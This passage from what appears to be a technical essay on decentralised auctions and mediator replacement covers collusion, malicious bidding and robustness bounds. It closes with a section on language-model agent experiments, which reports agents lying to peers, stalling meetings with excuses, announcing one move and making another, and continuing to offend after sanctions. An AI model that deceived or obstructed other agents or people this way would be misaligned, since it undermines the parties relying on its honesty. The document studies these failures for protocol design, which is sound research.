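### Aborts, collusion and malice

The proof assumed that nobody gains from stopping the sale. Suppose X and Y compete for the same customers, and Y gains 30 whenever X gets no bandwidth. Y earns 20 from the sale and 30 from an abort, so it will cause an abort if it can. Forfeiting a deposit of more than 10 would make the abort worse for Y than the sale, provided the others can tell who caused it.

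In an asynchronous network, honest processes often cannot tell a cheat from a process that is merely slow. Geffner and Halpern prove that, in their protocol, if fewer than a third of the processes are dishonest, the cheats can keep honest processes from finishing but cannot make them finish with a wrong result. They also prove that once 2t + 1 honest processes finish, where t is the maximum number of cheats, all the honest processes do. With five processes and one cheat, either all four honest processes finish or at least two of them are left waiting. If the waiting processes have left instructions that punish everyone in that event, a rational cheat has no reason to block the protocol.

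Collusion is harder to deal with because colluders don't have to break any rules. Suppose Y agrees to bid zero. X and Z are then the only serious bidders for two units, so the price is zero. X earns 100 and can share it with Y, while honest bidding would have earned them only 60 together. The total value of the allocation falls from 180 to 160, and the gateways earn nothing. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows that this example is typical. Colluders in a VCG auction never win more items than they would by bidding honestly, and each bids either zero or its true values. The paper concludes that collusion does serious harm only when the coalition is large, but two bidders out of three are a large coalition. A reserve price above 40 would make this agreement unprofitable, since X would then earn less than 60.

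A malicious participant can also do harm within the rules. For example, Z could read the other bids and then bid 79 to raise the price for X and Y. No fine can deter this, because nobody can prove that Z's true value isn't 79, but sealed bids make it risky.

Malice is most dangerous where participants influence each other's payments, as in M-DPOP, where each one reports how much the others' presence costs it. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) criticises earlier designs for neglecting this danger. In its mechanism, the participants jointly solve the problem for the whole group, then again with each participant left out in turn. Each participant submits its solutions to a central authority, which takes the median so that one false solution cannot move the result arbitrarily far. The authority also filters the data from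 the computation before it sets the payments. Zhong and Angeli prove that honesty and efficiency hold asymptotically, not exactly after a fixed number of steps.

Eliaz's *Fault Tolerant Implementation* sets a stricter standard. Up to k players may be faulty, and each of the others must have a strategy that is a best response to the non-faulty players, whoever the faulty ones are and whatever they do. A truthful bid meets this standard if the faulty bidders' bids cannot depend on X's, but not if those bidders can react to X's bid, as Z did when it always bid 1 less. Designers can protect some mechanisms against faulty participants without a centre that hears from everyone directly, but they still need an honest planner somewhere on the network, or at least an honest bank.

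### How many participants can replace a centre

A more general theory covers any game that players could play with a trusted mediator, who collects their private information and tells each of them what to do. It describes when the players can get the same result just by exchanging messages. Geffner and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, explain that the result must be a (k, t)-robust equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no coalition of t malicious players can make anyone else worse off, and no coalition of k rational players can gain by deviating, even with the malicious players' help.

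Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern showed in 2006 how players can replace a mediator under this standard. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2018), Abraham, Dolev and Halpern give the full list of conditions and prove that none can be weakened in general. The last row of the table is the asynchronous bound, which Geffner and Halpern proved is also tight.

| What the players have | Number of players needed | Minimum for k = 1, t = 0 | Minimum for k = t = 1 |
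|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels with a time limit on messages | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| The same, plus a punishment and knowledge of each other's motives | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| Broadcast | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted list of public keys | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |
| Private channels without a time limit | n > 4k + 4t | 5 | 9 |

In the rows for broadcast and cryptography, the guarantee is slightly weaker, because a deviation may still gain a player some tiny amount.

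Broadcast lowers the number of players required from three times the number of deviators to twice that number, because deviators can no longer tell different players different things. Threatening a punishment that leaves everyone worse off reduces the number of players needed for each rational deviator, but not for each malicious one, who may not care about being punished. In one of their proofs, Abraham and colleagues model a rational player as a Byzantine process that is deterred by the risk of being caught.

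A punishment also works only while the players still have something to lose. Abraham and colleagues prove that three players who rely on punishment cannot, in general, replace a mediator in any fixed number of rounds, because the threat stops working at some point before the end. The conversation must be able to last an unpredictable number of rounds, although the average can be small.

These theorems preserve whatever robustness the mechanism had with the mediator, but they add none. The gateway auction had little robustness to preserve. Even with an honest centre, Z can hurt X and Y by bidding 79, so the auction does not withstand one malicious player. X and Y can also gain by colluding, so it does not withstand a coalition of two. That leaves k = 1 and t = 0, for which five participants are just enough in an asynchronous network and more than enough in a synchronous one. These minimums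 are worst cases that apply only to some games. An auction that can publish its bids afterwards has weaker requirements than a game in which the mediator has to keep secrets.

### Which networks allow it

All these bounds assume that every player can reach every other. When messages have to pass through rivals, Monderer and Tennenholtz's solution requires two-way links and two separate paths from each participant to an honest centre. *Mechanism design and communication networks* (Renou and Tomala, 2012) shows that a weaker condition is enough. Each participant needs a path to the centre that follows the direction of the links, plus either a direct link to the centre or two separate paths that may ignore the direction.

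Suppose Y can send messages only to X, X can send only to the centre, and Z can send to both Y and the centre. Y's messages to the centre must pass through its rival X, but Z can supply a key without going through X. Y's value is high with probability 1/3 and low with probability 2/3.

1. Z draws a random key between 0 and 1 and sends it to Y and to the centre.
2. Y draws a random number, which is below 1/3 if its value is high and 1/3 or more if its value is low.
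3. Y adds the key, drops any whole part, and sends the result to X.
4. X forwards the result to the centre, which subtracts the key and adds 1 if the answer is negative.

If the key is 0.7 and Y draws 0.2 for a high value, X receives 0.9 and the centre recovers 0.2. If X forwards 0.1 instead, the centre gets 0.4 and concludes that Y's value is low. But X sees only a random number, so whatever it forwards, the centre will read a high value with probability 1/3. X already expected that probability, so it gains nothing on average. Z gains nothing by sending Y and the centre different keys, for the same reason.

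This argument requires that X and Z agree that the probability is 1/3, and that Y's type does not affect what X and Z want. Neither condition is necessary if there is an outcome that everybody considers the worst, such as cancelling the sale for good. In that case, Z sends many keys, say 100. Y uses one of them to encrypt its value and sends X the encrypted value in that key's place, along with the 99 unused keys. The centre compares this list with Z's and expects exactly one difference. X does not know which entry is the encrypted value, so if it changes one at random, it has a 99% chance of creating a second difference and triggering the worst outcome.

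Renou and Tomala also prove that their condition is necessary. If every path from Y to the centre runs through X, even when links can be followed in either direction, there are mechanisms that no protocol can protect.

A different limit applies when participants do not want to collect all the information in one place. In a local algorithm, each participant exchanges messages only with its neighbours, for a small number of rounds. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran study local algorithms that the participants run themselves. Their main example is a network in which neighbours cannot both be active, as with radio stations that would interfere with each other.

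Suppose station A values being active at 100. It has three neighbours, which each value being active at 30 and are not linked to one another. VCG activates A, because 100 is more than 90, and charges it the 90 that the others lose, so A gains 10. But A can tell each neighbour that A has no other neighbours. Each of them then calculates that A should win and pay 30. All three agree on the result, so nobody detects the lie, and A gains 70.

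Hirvonen and Ranjbaran prove that this problem affects a class of algorithms. Honesty is not an ex post Nash equilibrium if a participant sits between separate parts of a network and can send each part different reports that lead to the same outcome and payment, and the participant prefers that result to the honest one. Broadcasting all the values to everyone would expose A's conflicting reports, but the algorithm would no longer be local.

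They also found a mechanism that escapes this limit. Neighbours compare their bids directly, and a station becomes active if it beats all its remaining neighbours. Each pair of neighbours breaks ties by combining random bits from both sides, so that neither controls the result. Nobody has to believe what a neighbour passes on about the rest of the network, except for information that affects only someone else's payment.

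The drawback is a worse allocation. If A's value were 60, the best choice would be to activate the three neighbours, for a total of 90, but this mechanism would activate A. It guarantees only a fraction 1/Δ of the best total value, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any station has. The proof also assumes that participants lose nothing by sending messages, that penalties always deter provable cheating, and that participants cooperate when they are indifferent.

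### Experiments with language-model agents

The proofs assume that participants can carry out the protocol and respond to incentives. Recent experiments test both assumptions on agents built from large language models.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number. Each agent started with a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of those starting numbers. In each round, every agent broadcast a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The software made equivocation impossible, and no agent had a stake in which number won. In 600 runs without dishonest agents, the groups reached a valid agreement within 50 rounds only 41.6% of the time. Most failures were timeouts, not wrong results. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in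 15.8%. Merely mentioning that dishonest agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Ordinary code can repair much of this. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on a small Llama model. They added a filter that discards the few highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them. With four dishonest agents and a filter that removed six proposals from each end, the success rate rose from 20% to 100% over ten runs. The dishonest agents had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes, so a subtler attack might do better. The gateways could not use this filter on bids, because the highest bids decide the sale, but they can let ordinary code run the protocol and have the model choose only the bid.

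Both experiments used small models. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 on scheduling meetings, with ten runs for each setting. In one task, a professor's agent had to find a time for a meeting with several teaching assistants. When the agents exchanged private messages and each kept a single memory of all its conversations, groups that used only GPT-5.4 needed more than 200 messages on average with five assistants. They needed about 10 with a group channel that delivered every message to everyone in the same order.

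The group channel also rules out equivocation, but it did not stop one agent from stalling with excuses. With five assistants, one of them a staller, the success rate fell from 60% to 10% for groups using only GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 50% when Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor. Chugh and colleagues attribute this to the task not specifying how many participants were enough to go ahead or who could postpone the meeting. An auction needs similar rules for closing a phase.

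Agents also believed false statements. In another test, one agent falsely told another that a prior commitment had been cancelled. The lie worked in every run with GPT-5.4 alone and in 20% to 30% of runs with mixed groups. Ensuring that everyone receives the same message does not prevent this, because an agent can tell everyone the same lie, and no payment rule made honesty worthwhile.

Some agents do not act in their own interest even when they know that a peer is cheating. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports on a game in which four players each earn 10 if all of them hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare always earns 3, and one who hunts a stag without the full group earns nothing. One player always announced "stag" and then hunted a hare. Among the others, 98% hunted the stag in the first round, and between 27% and 43% still did in the next four rounds, although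 they had seen the betrayal and earned nothing each time. Mixtral and DeepSeek models mostly switched to hares and earned 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama models mostly persisted and earned 0.45. A designer who assumes that all participants are rational will misjudge such a group, because some agents remain easy to exploit after others have adapted.

Even a strategyproof rule works only if participants recognise that reporting truthfully is their best choice. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that people often fail to bid truthfully in sealed second-price auctions and do better when the price rises on a clock. It sets up the same comparison for language-model agents, with three bidders. For the gateways, a simple remedy is to instruct every agent to bid its owner's value.

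Penalties are the weakest part of the theory when the participants are language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish others in a game where each decides how much to contribute to a common pool. Punishment is known to raise contributions among people, but it did not increase cooperation among the agents at any model size tested. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents that could both reward and punish strongly preferred to reward, whereas people in an earlier study punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society with rules and sanctions. In one study, an agent whose profile told it to create conflict received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Across all the sanctioned agents, the median time to the next offence was one hour of game time.

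The fine in the formula can still deter cheating if whoever writes the agent's instructions pays it. A bidder's owner loses money when the gateways take the deposit, and can then change or withdraw the program. The deposit should therefore belong to the owner, and detection should be likely enough that the owner learns from a single sale that cheating loses money.
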